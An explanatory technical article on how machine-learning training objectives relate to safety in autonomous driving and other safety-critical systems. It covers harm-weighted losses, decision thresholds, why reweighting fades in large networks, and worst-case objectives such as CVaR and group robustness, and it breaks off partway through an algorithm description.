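# Training objectives for safety-critical machine learning, and how training relates to safety performance

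## What standard training optimises, and how that differs from safety

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples instead of hand-written rules. To build a program that finds pedestrians in camera images, a developer collects many images in which people have marked the pedestrians, then runs an algorithm that adjusts a flexible formula until its outputs mostly match the marks. The adjusted formula is called the model. Engineers now put such models into cars, aircraft, robots and medical equipment, where a wrong output can injure someone.

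Standard training usually aims for a small average error on the training examples. Safety engineers want the whole machine to cause little harm, counting both how often it hurts people and how badly. The two aims overlap a good deal, since a model that is wrong about everything is not safe, but a change that reduces average error can increase harm, and vice versa.

### Training and the average loss

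A model is a function $h$ with many adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters. A modern image-recognition network has millions or billions of them. Given an input $x$, say a camera frame, the model returns an output $h(x)$, say "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". A loss function $L$ scores how wrong that one output is against the correct label $y$. For a predicted distance or speed, a typical choice is the squared difference $(h(x)-y)^2$. With $m$ training examples, standard training tries to make this quantity small:

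$$\hat{R}(h) = \frac{L(h(x_1), y_1) + L(h(x_2), y_2) + \dots + L(h(x_m), y_m)}{m}$$

Standard training minimises the average loss over the training examples. Learning theorists call this average the empirical risk, and minimising it empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Each of the $m$ examples has a weight of $1/m$, regardless of its content.

Gradient descent minimises the loss in small steps. At each step, the algorithm works out how steeply a slight increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, then adjusts all the parameters to reduce it. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, cautions that training rarely reaches zero loss, and that even a model with zero loss on its training images may go wrong on new ones. Statistical guarantees for new data exist, but their assumptions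 do not hold in practice.

The developer of a classifier cares about the number of wrong answers, but gradient descent can't minimise that number directly because it has no useful slope. A slight change to a parameter usually leaves the count unchanged, until the answer for some image changes from right to wrong and the count rises by one. Developers therefore minimise a smooth substitute, which for classifiers is most often cross-entropy. The model outputs a probability for each possible label, and the loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the correct label. With logarithms to base 2, the loss for a frame showing a pedestrian is 0.15 if the model gave "pedestrian" a probability of 0.9, 1 if it gave 0.5, and 6.6 if it gave 0.01.

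Cross-entropy can stand in for the error rate during training because it is an upper bound on it. When a model misclassifies an example, it has given the correct label at most half the probability, so the base-2 loss on that example is at least 1. The average cross-entropy therefore cannot fall below the error rate. *Improving SAM Requires Rethinking its Optimization Formulation* (2024) states the general requirement that a substitute should be a differentiable upper bound on the misclassification error, so that lowering the bound also lowers the error.

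Theorists have proved more than a loose upper bound. *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* (2023) explains that, in the limit, a model that nearly minimises cross-entropy over all possible functions also nearly minimises the error rate. Because real training searches only a restricted family of models, the same paper also proves bounds that hold for such a family. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) makes the related point that consistency, the property that holds in the limit, is weaker than a bound that quantifies the remaining gap. These results connect cross-entropy to the number of errors but don't cover the further step from errors to injury.

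### Two meanings of "risk"

The vocabulary makes that missing step easy to overlook. In learning theory, a model's risk is its expected loss, $R(h)=\mathbb{E}[L(h(X),Y)]$, the average loss over every case that the source of the training data could produce. Nobody knows that source exactly, so the risk can only be estimated, and the estimate is called the empirical risk.

Safety engineers and learning theorists mean different things by "risk". *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) quotes the aviation standard ARP4754A, which defines risk as the frequency of an occurrence combined with its level of severity. The white paper, written by a working group from Airbus, Renault, Thales, the French railways and several research institutes, notes in a footnote that the statistical notion of risk is unrelated to this one. The National Academies similarly define safety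 risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and they call a system safe when its safety risk is below the level that society tolerates. "Risk minimisation" in the learning-theory sense therefore does not mean making a system safer.

Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, tried to describe training and safety in the same terms. He used a general definition from the engineering literature, in which an unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if its cost passes some threshold, and safety means reducing both the expected cost of harms and epistemic uncertainty about them. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that more knowledge could in principle remove, and it includes situations where even the probabilities are unknown. ERM meets this definition only in part, because it lowers an expected cost but does not address epistemic uncertainty, and the cost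 it lowers is an abstract distance between a prediction and a label.

Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, note that the ordinary loss depends only on the prediction $h(x)$ and the truth $y$, while human cost also depends on the situation $x$. A loss that tracked harm would therefore have the form $L(x, h(x), y)$, and it might exceed the harm threshold in some situations but not in others.

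Varshney's first paper also divided applications into two types. In Type A (medical diagnosis, loan approval, prison sentencing), predictions are few, the data may not be representative, and mistakes change people's lives. In Type B (choosing a news story for a web portal, setting the compression of a video stream), there are billions of data points and little is at stake. He thought ERM was sufficient for Type B. A self-driving car fits neither type well, because it makes an enormous number of predictions and any of them might matter. The longer paper sorts applications differently and puts cars and surgical robots in a separate group called "cyber-physical systems".

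Delseny and colleagues see a mismatch between Varshney's definition and the aviation one. An expected cost adds all harms together, so avoiding enough nuisances can in principle offset a death. Aviation practice instead sets a maximum rate for each level of severity. The regulations for large transport aircraft require that no single failure cause the loss of a function as critical as flight control, and that its loss occur no more than $10^{-9}$ times per hour. Reducing minor events does not relax either requirement.

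### Two pedestrian detectors

An invented example shows how far error count and harm can diverge. Suppose two detectors process the same 10,000 camera frames, and a missed pedestrian causes 1,000 units of harm while a false alarm causes 1.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 90 | 40 |
| Missed pedestrians | 10 | 40 |
| Total errors | 100 | 80 |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 99.2% |
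| Harm score | 10,090 | 40,040 |

Choosing the model with fewer errors means choosing B, which causes roughly four times as much harm as A. The exact weight given to a miss hardly affects this ranking. A is safer whenever a miss is more than 5/3 times as harmful as a false alarm, because B's 30 extra misses then outweigh the 50 false alarms it avoids. Delseny and colleagues describe the same case qualitatively. They class missing a pedestrian as catastrophic, but detecting one who is not there as only "major", since it could lead to useless abrupt braking.

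The penalties still need to be chosen carefully. A detector that raised the alarm on every frame would miss nobody and have a total penalty of at most 10,000, slightly better than A's, but it would make the car undriveable. One unit per false alarm is reasonable for occasional braking but far too low for constant braking, and a fixed penalty per frame can't reflect that difference.

### Five gaps between average loss and safety

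The two detectors differ because loss is not the same as harm. In *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, a car-industry paper on neural networks for highly automated driving, Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020) remark that most existing losses, including cross-entropy and squared error, were designed to reach accurate models quickly, without considering safety requirements. Their example of a more safety-minded aim is better recognition of pedestrians along the driving path. Missing a person the car is about to reach matters more than missing one on the far pavement, but a standard loss penalises both misses equally. Sometimes people do not even agree on whose interests the loss should reflect. In Varshney's loan example, the applicant wants approval, the lender wants repayment, and society wants equal treatment of protected groups, while the usual loss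 matches the lender's view.

Averages also hide rare cases, even when every error is weighted correctly, unless the weights make up for the rarity. Suppose one frame in 200 shows a pedestrian at night in the rain. A model that misses half of those pedestrians and gets everything else right has an accuracy of 99.75%. According to the National Academies, statistical learning tends to reach a low overall error by giving up performance on rare cases to gain it on common ones. They mention a classifier for bears and dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence for a bear. That rule adds very little to the average error as long as bears without snow are scarce in the data. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that where data are sparse, the model's behaviour depends on the built-in biases of the model family and hardly at all on evidence. This is one reason why two models with equal loss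 can behave differently in use.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the inputs it receives in use. The National Academies list three causes. The training data may cover some conditions poorly, as when a system learns stop signs from clear photographs and then has to recognise them in harsh weather. The data may come from a simulator, often because the dangerous situations are too rare to record. Or the mix of cases may change so that rare ones become common, as when a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital is used at a hospital that mainly treats military veterans or rural patients. Sämann and colleagues expect a driving network trained on European-looking cities to lose accuracy in Asia, and note that changing the camera's mounting position can also reduce accuracy. The average in the ERM formula covers only the training conditions,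 so a low value gives no assurance about performance in new ones.

Even when training and operating conditions match, a system meets only finitely many cases in operation, while the theory behind ERM concerns long-run averages. Suppose a clinic uses a diagnostic model with a true error rate of 1% on 20 patients. The chance of at least one error is $1-0.99^{20}$, about 18%, in which case the clinic's error rate is at least 5%. Varshney and Alemzadeh note that when cases are few, the error rate in operation can be much larger than the true rate, even for the best possible model. For a model that will see only a handful of patients, Varshney would care less about the average error than about the maximum.

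Finally, Sämann and colleagues distinguish an "error", a measurable malfunction of the network, from a "failure", a malfunction of the whole vehicle, and insist that not every error leads to a failure. Detector A's ten missed frames give the same error count however they are distributed, but the distribution affects the danger. If each frame misses a different pedestrian, software that tracks objects over time will probably fill the gaps. If ten consecutive frames miss the same pedestrian, then at ten frames per second a car doing 50 km/h travels 14 metres without detecting that person. Other parts of the system can also compensate for a weak component. For instance, a radar may still work when the camera does not, as long as the same fog does not disable both.

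This last gap also affects testing. Open-loop evaluation, like ERM on recorded examples, scores a model's outputs against data that those outputs cannot change. Closed-loop evaluation lets the outputs affect what the system encounters next. For example, a steering model might drift ten centimetres to the left every second. On a recording of a human driver, each new frame shows the car back in the middle of the lane, so the model's error looks small and constant. On a road, or in a simulator that responds to the steering, the drift adds up and the car leaves the lane.

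The National Academies draw a related distinction between evaluating a model by itself and evaluating the integrated system in its real environment. They say the second kind of evaluation is largely a "green field" for systems that contain machine learning.

### From a score on a dataset to a failure rate

Safety standards ask for failures per hour, and machine-learning tests report errors per image. Delseny and colleagues show what the conversion takes. One needs to know how many demands per hour the world places on the component. If a car in a city has one obstacle to recognise per minute and the model errs on one in a thousand, that makes 0.06 failures per hour, or one in about 17 hours of driving. In the countryside, with one obstacle per hour, the very same model gives one failure in a thousand hours. So a score on a dataset does not fix a failure rate until somebody has specified the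 use. (The conversion counts every recognition error as a failure, which is the pessimistic assumption.)

There must also be some reason to believe that the score will hold outside the dataset. The classical tool is a theorem of Vapnik and Chervonenkis, which applies to two-class problems. With high probability, the error in operation exceeds the error in training by no more than a margin $\delta$, which shrinks roughly like $\sqrt{VC/N}$, where $N$ is the number of training examples and $VC$ measures the complexity of the model family. For a complexity of $10^5$, a deep-learning example from the white paper, a margin of $10^{-5}$ requires about $10^{15}$ examples. A camera running at 30 frames per second would take around a million years to collect them. The theorem also assumes that the examples come independently from the same source as the cases in use, so it does not cover distribution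 shift. Tighter bounds existed for some special cases, but Delseny and colleagues concluded in 2021 that nobody had a practical way to link error probabilities on a dataset to error probabilities in reality. They also listed as open challenges how to design loss functions that take safety objectives into account and how to estimate the harm associated with each event.

Four years later, the National Academies wrote that the best computer-vision algorithm classifies 97.0% of images correctly on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, while a common baseline for a safety-critical system is an error rate of $10^{-9}$. Existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close this gap.

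The comparison is somewhat loose. The report cites *EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019) for the 97.0%, but that paper's abstract gives 84.3% for the model's first guess. The higher figure is probably the share of images for which the right label was among the model's five best guesses. The units also differ if $10^{-9}$ is a rate per hour, as in aviation, because 97.0% is a rate per image. At one obstacle per minute, a 3% error rate comes to 1.8 errors per hour. The target of $10^{-9}$ is also not right everywhere, because tolerable risk depends on the application. According to the report's first chapter, traffic lights might need only the lowest of four safety levels, while fly-by-wire flight control needs the highest. The gap is still enormous on any reading, and the exact figures do not affect the committee's conclusion that engineers must design systems that meet the target even though their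 learned components cannot.

The committee finds that current components fall short because the statistical assumptions behind them "discount rare events", and because nobody can guarantee that they will work equally well in every condition they may encounter. In its chapter on engineering, the committee favours starting from a catalogue of scenarios, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing. Engineers would then set a required accuracy for each scenario according to the possible harm, and collect training data until the component reaches it. This approach abandons averaging over one fixed distribution, which is a larger change than adopting a new loss function.

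### The case for ERM

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is still the default, for decent reasons. It requires only examples and a loss function, without a list of hazards, a table of costs or a guess about how conditions will change. It also has a well-developed theory, in which the empirical risk converges to the true risk as examples accumulate, provided the model family is not too rich. Varshney criticises ERM but accepts that it captures the risk component of safety. Varshney and Alemzadeh consider its explicit optimisation an advantage that other branches of engineering do not always have, since it automatically lowers the probability of harm.

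Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) has also been hard to beat on unfamiliar domains, where it is supposed to be weak. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) compared ERM with eight methods designed for generalising to such domains, using seven image datasets and the same conditions for all. ERM matched or beat the specialised methods, with an average accuracy of 67.0% on domains absent from training. That average includes 98.0% on rotated digits but only 47.2% on photographs from wildlife cameras at new locations, so it does not prove that ERM copes well with distribution shift. The comparison did show that a method designed for unfamiliar domains does not necessarily perform better on them than ERM. However, the result dates from 2020, and average accuracy does not show which errors remain or how much harm they cause.

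The best argument for ERM may be that a model can improve on every kind of error at once. A third detector with 45 false alarms and 5 misses on the 10,000 frames would make half as many errors of each kind as A, so it would do less harm than A however the two kinds are weighted. More data and better networks often improve models in this way, and while they do, minimising the average loss is a good safety policy. It can fail when a model makes fewer errors in total but more of the errors that do most harm, as B does. How often that happens in real systems, and whether a lower loss makes a car drive more safely, have to be tested by experiment, because neither follows from the formula.

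## Weighting errors by the harm they cause

Detector B in the pedestrian example made fewer errors than detector A but did more harm, because it missed more people. The obvious fix is to weight each kind of error by the harm it causes and minimise the total weight of the errors instead of their number. Engineers can apply the weights after training, when the system turns a probability into a decision, or during training, in the loss function.

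### The decision threshold

Suppose a detector outputs a probability $p$ that a pedestrian is ahead, and the car either brakes or drives on. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule, which is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. If correct decisions cost nothing, braking has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false alarm}}$ and driving on has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. Braking is cheaper when

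$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If needless braking has a weight of 1 and failing to brake for a pedestrian has a weight of 1,000, the car should brake whenever the chance of a pedestrian exceeds 1/1001, or about 0.1%. Equal weights give a threshold of 0.5, the usual default in software. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a tutorial for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, says this default is most likely not optimal for a task with its own error weights.

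Moving the threshold requires no retraining, and a team can move it again if the harm from each kind of error changes. But the classifier's probabilities must be accurate near 0.001, which is hard to check because a team would need about 10,000 frames with a true probability of 0.001 to expect even ten pedestrians. Delseny and colleagues warn that reading a classifier's output as its confidence is usually wrong unless the developer takes particular care, for instance by calibrating the outputs on a separate dataset.

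### The same costs inside the loss

The alternative is to multiply the cross-entropy on each training example by the cost of getting it wrong:

$$L = \begin{cases} -C_{\text{miss}}\,\log p & \text{if there is a pedestrian}\\ -C_{\text{false alarm}}\,\log(1-p) & \text{if there is none}\end{cases}$$

Take a group of similar frames in which the true chance of a pedestrian is $q$. The output that minimises the average weighted loss on them is

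$$p = \frac{C_{\text{miss}}\,q}{C_{\text{miss}}\,q + C_{\text{false alarm}}\,(1-q)}$$

This is above 0.5 exactly when $q$ is above the threshold derived earlier. In theory, then, a weighted loss with the default threshold leads to the same decisions as an ordinary loss with the lowered threshold. But the weighted output can no longer be read as a probability, since it is 0.91 when the true chance is 1%. A team that both weights the loss and lowers the threshold counts the harm twice, and its car would brake when the true chance is only one in a million.

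Elkan also proved a theorem about a third method, changing the proportion of negative examples in the training set. With the costs used here, this would mean keeping one of every thousand frames without a pedestrian.

The equivalence assumes a model flexible enough to give the ideal output for every input. A less flexible model has to make errors somewhere, and the weights influence where. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) gives the example of a straight line fitted to curved data, where different weights usually produce a different line. A threshold can't change what the model learns, because it is applied to finished scores. If a detector gives the same score to a half-hidden child and a bush, no threshold will separate them, but training with a higher penalty for missed children might teach the network the difference.

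Changing the loss also lets the penalty depend on the situation as well as on the type of error. It works for outputs such as an object's position, which have no yes-or-no threshold to move.

### Weighting pedestrians by danger

*A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues, 2024) gives every pedestrian in the training images a criticality score $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. Two thirds of the score depends on the earliest time at which the region the car could reach overlaps the region the pedestrian could reach. The remaining third depends on distance, because a slow car can reach so little ground that someone standing right next to it looks safe on the time measure.

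Their detectors normally train with focal loss, a variant of cross-entropy that shrinks the loss on examples the model already gets right. Lyssenko and colleagues subtracted $\kappa$ from its exponent:

$$L = -\alpha\,(1-p)^{\gamma-\kappa}\,\log p, \qquad \gamma = 2$$

Here $\alpha$ is a constant. For a pedestrian with $\kappa = 0$, the loss is unchanged. For one with $\kappa = 1$, it rises by a factor of $1/(1-p)$, which is 10 at $p = 0.9$ but only 1.1 at $p = 0.1$. The relative increase is therefore smallest for the pedestrians the detector comes closest to missing. This is odd for a safety loss, although focal loss already gives those cases most of the weight.

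The team tested two detectors, RetinaNet and FCOS, on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded city drives. It counted a pedestrian as critical if a collision was possible within 1.7 seconds and the distance was under 20 metres. RetinaNet went from detecting 88.1% of critical pedestrians to 90.6%, and FCOS went from 91.8% to 95.0%. There were only 159 such pedestrians, so RetinaNet detected four more and FCOS five more.

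A cruder change, lowering the exponent to 1 for every pedestrian, brought RetinaNet to 89.9%, one pedestrian fewer than with the new loss, but FCOS fell to 83.0%. Weighting by distance alone detected as many critical pedestrians as the full score but produced more false detections. The loss does not weight false alarms by harm, because a falsely detected pedestrian has no true position from which to compute criticality. Lyssenko and colleagues leave that problem for later work.

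### A loss for boxes that are too far away

A detector for driving also has to place a box around each object. If the box for a truck ahead is one metre too far away, the planning software treats a metre of occupied road as free. If the box is a metre too near, the car brakes a little early. The standard score for a box is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and it is the same for both mistakes.

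Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, use a version called ego-centric IoU (EC-IoU), in which the near side of an object counts for more. Seen from above, with the car at the origin, let $G$ be the true box, $P$ the predicted box and $\rho$ the distance from the car. Each point of $G$ has the weight

$$\omega_G(x,y) = \left[\frac{\rho(\text{centre of } G)}{\rho(x,y)}\right]^{\alpha}$$

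The weight is 1 at the same distance as the centre, higher on the near side and lower on the far side. The exponent $\alpha$ controls how strong the effect is, and $\alpha = 0$ gives ordinary IoU. Writing $W(D)$ for the weighted area of a region $D$, the integral of $\omega_G$ over it, the score is

$$\text{EC-IoU}(P,G) = \frac{W(P \cap G)}{W(G) + \text{Area}(P) - \text{Area}(P \cap G)}$$

As an illustration, take a narrow object directly ahead that occupies the stretch from 8 to 12 metres. Shift a box of the right size by one metre either way:

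| Predicted box | IoU | EC-IoU, $\alpha=2$ | EC-IoU, $\alpha=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 11 m (too near) | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| 9 to 13 m (too far) | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.47 |

Both boxes miss one metre of the object, but the far box misses the stretch from 8 to 9 metres, where the weights are highest, while the near box misses the stretch from 11 to 12 metres, where they are lowest. The denominator is the same in both cases, so the far box scores lower. A perfect box still scores 1, so the weighting affects only how imperfect boxes rank. Exact integration would be too slow for training, so Liao and colleagues multiply each region's ordinary area by an average of the weights at its corners.

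They first used the loss to fine-tune, or continue training, two already trained camera-based detectors, PGD and PETR, with three runs per variant. The safety-oriented scores and the ordinary accuracy scores both improved slightly compared with the same amount of extra training on the original loss.

The more ambitious test used SparseDrive, a single network that takes in camera images, detects objects, predicts their motion and plans a path for the car. Its training objective adds up losses for detection, mapping, motion prediction, planning and depth. Liao and colleagues added the EC-IoU loss to the detection part and left the rest alone. They trained each variant ten times and averaged the results:

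| | Original loss | With EC-IoU, $\alpha=2$ | With EC-IoU, $\alpha=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | 0.111% | 0.086% | 0.078% |
| Detection score (NDS) | 52.43 | 51.68 | 51.46 |
| EC-IoU | 42.46% | 43.15% | 43.25% |
| Distance from the human driver's path | 0.59 m | 0.60 m | 0.60 m |

NDS is the standard overall score for detection on nuScenes. With the stronger weighting, NDS fell by about one point while the collision rate fell by 30%. A developer who chose between these models by NDS would have picked the one with the most collisions.

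These collisions happened only on paper, however. The rate comes from comparing planned paths with recorded nuScenes scenes, which makes it an open-loop evaluation. The change is also small, from about 11 collisions per 10,000 planned paths to about 8, and Liao and colleagues give no spread across the ten runs, so some of it may be chance. Their claim of improved "system-level safety" needs a closed-loop test of this loss. (An earlier study by the group did find that a related score tracked collisions in simulation, but it compared different detectors.)

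### When the dangerous cases are missing

Multiplying the loss on accidents by a thousand has no effect if the training data contain no accidents. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, addresses this problem in world models, which generate video of what will happen next if the car follows a given path. Ordinary driving recordings almost always end safely, even when they contain a dangerous moment, so a model trained on them learns to predict that danger will pass on its own.

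The ordinary loss weights every part of the image equally, so it depends mostly on the background. The Wisconsin team's loss keeps a base weight of 1 everywhere and adds weight in regions that contain other road users. The team also changed the data by mixing nuScenes clips with clips from real accident videos, in roughly equal amounts after balancing.

It then gave the model the view from half a second before each of 100 real collisions. The model generated a collision in 86% of cases, compared with 9% for Vista and 12% for GEM, two earlier world models. When the older models failed to generate a collision, they often slowed the car contrary to its instructions or kept the other vehicle at a constant distance. On 50 accident-free clips from the same video collection, the new model generated a collision in 8% of cases, compared with 2% for each older model.

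In a small field test, a research van approached a pedestrian dummy on a cart, and the team used each model's videos to choose between braking and driving on. Once the dummy had started to cross, the team chose braking at every decision point with the new model's videos, but made the right choice only 30% of the time with Vista's. Before the crossing, the choice was always right with Vista and right 90% of the time with the new model, whose errors were all early braking. When errors are weighted by harm, as argued above, some early braking is worth accepting in return for fewer failures to brake.

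It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from the weighted loss. The main experiment on the loss alone measured how closely generated road users follow prescribed movements. The extra weight improved this, especially for pedestrians, but following prescribed movements is a different ability from anticipating a crash. The accident videos may account for most of the improvement.

### Why weights can lose their effect

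A more basic problem with weighting examples is that large networks can often fit their training data perfectly, leaving no training errors for the example weights to trade off against each other.

Byrd and Lipton showed this with a network that distinguishes cats from dogs. They multiplied the loss on one class by factors as small as 1/256, trained for 1,000 passes through the data, and tracked how many test images the network called dogs. The class weights had a large effect on this number early on, but no clear relation to it by the end. When they took a majority vote over nine runs for each weight, models with different weights agreed on 82% of test images on average. Individual runs with the same weight but different random starts agreed on 78%. The effect of weighting also faded in a language model trained to recognise paraphrases.

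A short calculation shows why. Let the margin $m$ measure how far an example's score lies on the correct side of the decision boundary. Its cross-entropy is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, which is close to $e^{-m}$ when $m$ is large. Multiplying by a weight $c$ gives

$$c\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\ln c)}$$

A weight of 1,000 therefore acts like subtracting 6.9 from the margin. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all its scores, so the margins grow without limit. Subtracting 6.9 makes a large difference to a margin of 5 but hardly any to a margin of 500. Earlier theory had shown that the boundary of a linear model ends up as far as possible from the nearest examples of both classes, and this position depends only on where the examples lie. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, developed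 a formal account for deep networks.

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extended the result to weights that change during training. The simplest case is a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples. Each step of gradient descent adds some combination of the training inputs to the parameters. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one sum of these steps fits every example exactly, so training ends there whatever the weights were. For very wide neural networks, the paper proved that the gap between weighted and ordinary training shrinks to zero as the width grows. That proof assumes a particular initialisation, a small learning rate and weights that settle at positive values, so it does not describe every practical network.

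Several remedies exist:

- **Stopping early.** The weights still matter before the network has fitted everything. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) analyses this in a simplified model of training.
- **Penalising large parameters.** This penalty, called L2 regularisation, keeps the margins from growing indefinitely. Byrd and Lipton found that it restored some of the effect, as did batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the image experiment and also found an effect with L2 but not with dropout. Zhai and colleagues add that the penalty must be strong enough to worsen the fit to the training data significantly.
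- **Changing the margin directly.** *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) reports earlier work in which a "vector scaling" loss overcame the problem. Such a loss multiplies the margin inside the exponential, as in $e^{-sm}$, with a smaller $s$ for the class that is costly to miss. A multiplier keeps its relative effect however large the margins become. *Deep Minimax Classifiers for Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) also adjusts the scores, after noting that ordinary weights damage the features a network learns and barely move its boundaries.
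- **Retraining only the last layer.** With fewer parameters than examples, this layer usually cannot fit everything, so weights matter again. *Thumb on the Scale* studies how to choose them in that setting.

With L2 regularisation, the influence of a safety weight depends on the strength of a penalty that is unrelated to harm, and Byrd and Lipton ask how to choose that strength. A developer has to measure the finished model's trade-off between misses and false alarms on new data, because a weight of 1,000 does not mean that the model treats a miss as 1,000 times worse than a false alarm.

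This does not contradict the results on pedestrians and boxes. Lyssenko and colleagues trained with their loss for only about four passes through the data, and real detectors rarely place every box perfectly, so the models probably still made errors, and weighting could reduce the more harmful ones at the expense of the less harmful ones. The same losses might achieve less in a much larger network or after much longer training.

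### Who sets the costs

A weighted loss needs a number for how many false alarms are as bad as one death. Aviation's limits on failure rates do not provide this number, and in practice the engineers who design the loss choose it. Lyssenko and colleagues counted time twice as much as distance, and Liao and colleagues tried exponents of 2 and 4. Both choices are reasonable, but neither comes from injury data.

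Underestimating the harm of a miss can do more harm than overestimating it by the same factor. Suppose the chance of a pedestrian ahead is 0.5% and a false alarm does 1 unit of harm. If a miss is really 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm but the developer used a ratio of 100, the car brakes only when the chance is above about 1%. It therefore drives on, with an expected harm of 5 units, when braking would have reduced that to about 1. If the true ratio is 100 and the developer used 1,000, the car brakes, with an expected harm of about 1 unit, when driving on would have reduced that to 0.5. In this example it is better to set the ratio too high than too low, up to the point where constant braking endangers the traffic behind the car.

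Weighting errors according to the situation can also go wrong if the rule for recognising danger is poor. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger et al., 2026) tested common rules on simulated accidents. Plain time-to-collision, which assumes that everyone keeps moving as they are, flagged only 3% of the critical pedestrians. The best of the established rules, a set of safe distances called RSS, flagged 28%, and the paper's own rule flagged 45%. These percentages depend on the paper's own definition of "critical", because no standard one exists. A loss weighted by plain time-to-collision would have treated nearly all the endangered pedestrians as unimportant. Lyssenko and colleagues' version considers every movement a pedestrian could make, which should avoid the worst of this problem.

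Physical measurements could replace some of the guesswork in weighting errors. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) measures a false alarm by the speed the car would lose unnecessarily, and a miss by the hardest braking the car would need to avoid a collision. One phantom object that lasted 19 seconds would have slowed the car by 26 km/h. Between 65% and 93% of the errors examined fell below the paper's thresholds for concern. Kaul and colleagues offer these measures for finding and ranking errors, and say they cannot replace closed-loop testing. Using the measures in a training loss would still require someone to decide how much lost speed is as bad as an emergency stop.

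## Training for the worst scenarios and groups

A developer who weights errors by harm still minimises an average, and that average can be low even if the model does very badly in a few rare situations. Several alternative objectives count only the part of the data on which the model currently does worst, so that part can change during training.

### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over a specified worst fraction of cases, such as the worst 10%. Suppose there are ten equally common scenarios. One model has a loss of 0.1 in nine of them and 5 in the tenth, while another has a loss of 0.7 in all ten. Minimizing average loss favors the first model (0.59 versus 0.7), while minimizing CVaR over the worst 10% favors the second (0.7 versus 5).

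| | Mean | CVaR, worst tenth | CVaR, worst fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.59 | 5 | 2.55 |
| Second model | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) selects the first model, while minimising CVaR over the worst tenth selects the second. The fraction, usually written $\alpha$, sets the degree of caution. CVaR equals the mean loss at $\alpha = 1$ and approaches the maximum loss as $\alpha$ shrinks.

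CVaR can also be written in a form that avoids sorting the losses, as in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026):

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_{t}\left\{t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L - t,\,0)\big]\right\}$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $t$ is a threshold. Cases with a loss below $t$ contribute nothing. For the first model, $t = 0.1$ gives $0.1 + 10 \times 0.49 = 5$, as in the table. The same paper analyses how unstable the objective becomes when few examples make up the tail. With 1,000 training examples and $\alpha = 1\%$, the objective depends only on the losses of the ten worst examples.

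Large networks add a practical difficulty because they are trained on small batches of data. A batch of 32 examples has a 72% chance of containing none of the worst 1%. *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* (2019) attributes the failure of the usual CVaR method on deep networks to the resulting noisy estimates. The algorithm it proposes starts with the mean loss and gradually samples difficult examples more often.

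### Distributionally robust optimisation

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the highest average loss over a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of possible data distributions:

$$\min_h\;\max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(h(x), y)\big]$$

For each model $h$, the inner part finds the distribution in $\mathcal{Q}$ on which that model does worst. The outer part picks the model whose worst result is least bad. CVaR is the special case in which $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every reweighting that gives no example more than $1/\alpha$ times its usual share. These reweightings change only how often cases occur, whereas adversarial training changes the inputs themselves.

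A very broad $\mathcal{Q}$ includes distributions that will never occur, and preparing for them makes a model needlessly pessimistic. Group DRO therefore uses a narrower set. The developer divides the training data into groups, and $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every mixture of them. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026), for example, groups patients by which medical tests their doctors ordered, since testing habits may change after training. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the highest of them, and the objective simplifies to

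$$\min_h\;\max_g\;\big(\text{average loss on group } g\big)$$

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, had already proposed a form of DRO with groups. The version now in common use for large networks comes from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Their algorithm works as follows:

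1. Give every group the same weight $q_g$.
2. Pick a group, draw some of its examples and measure their average loss $L_g$.
3. Multiply $q_g$ by $e^{\eta L_g}$, where $\eta$ is a small constant, and rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1.
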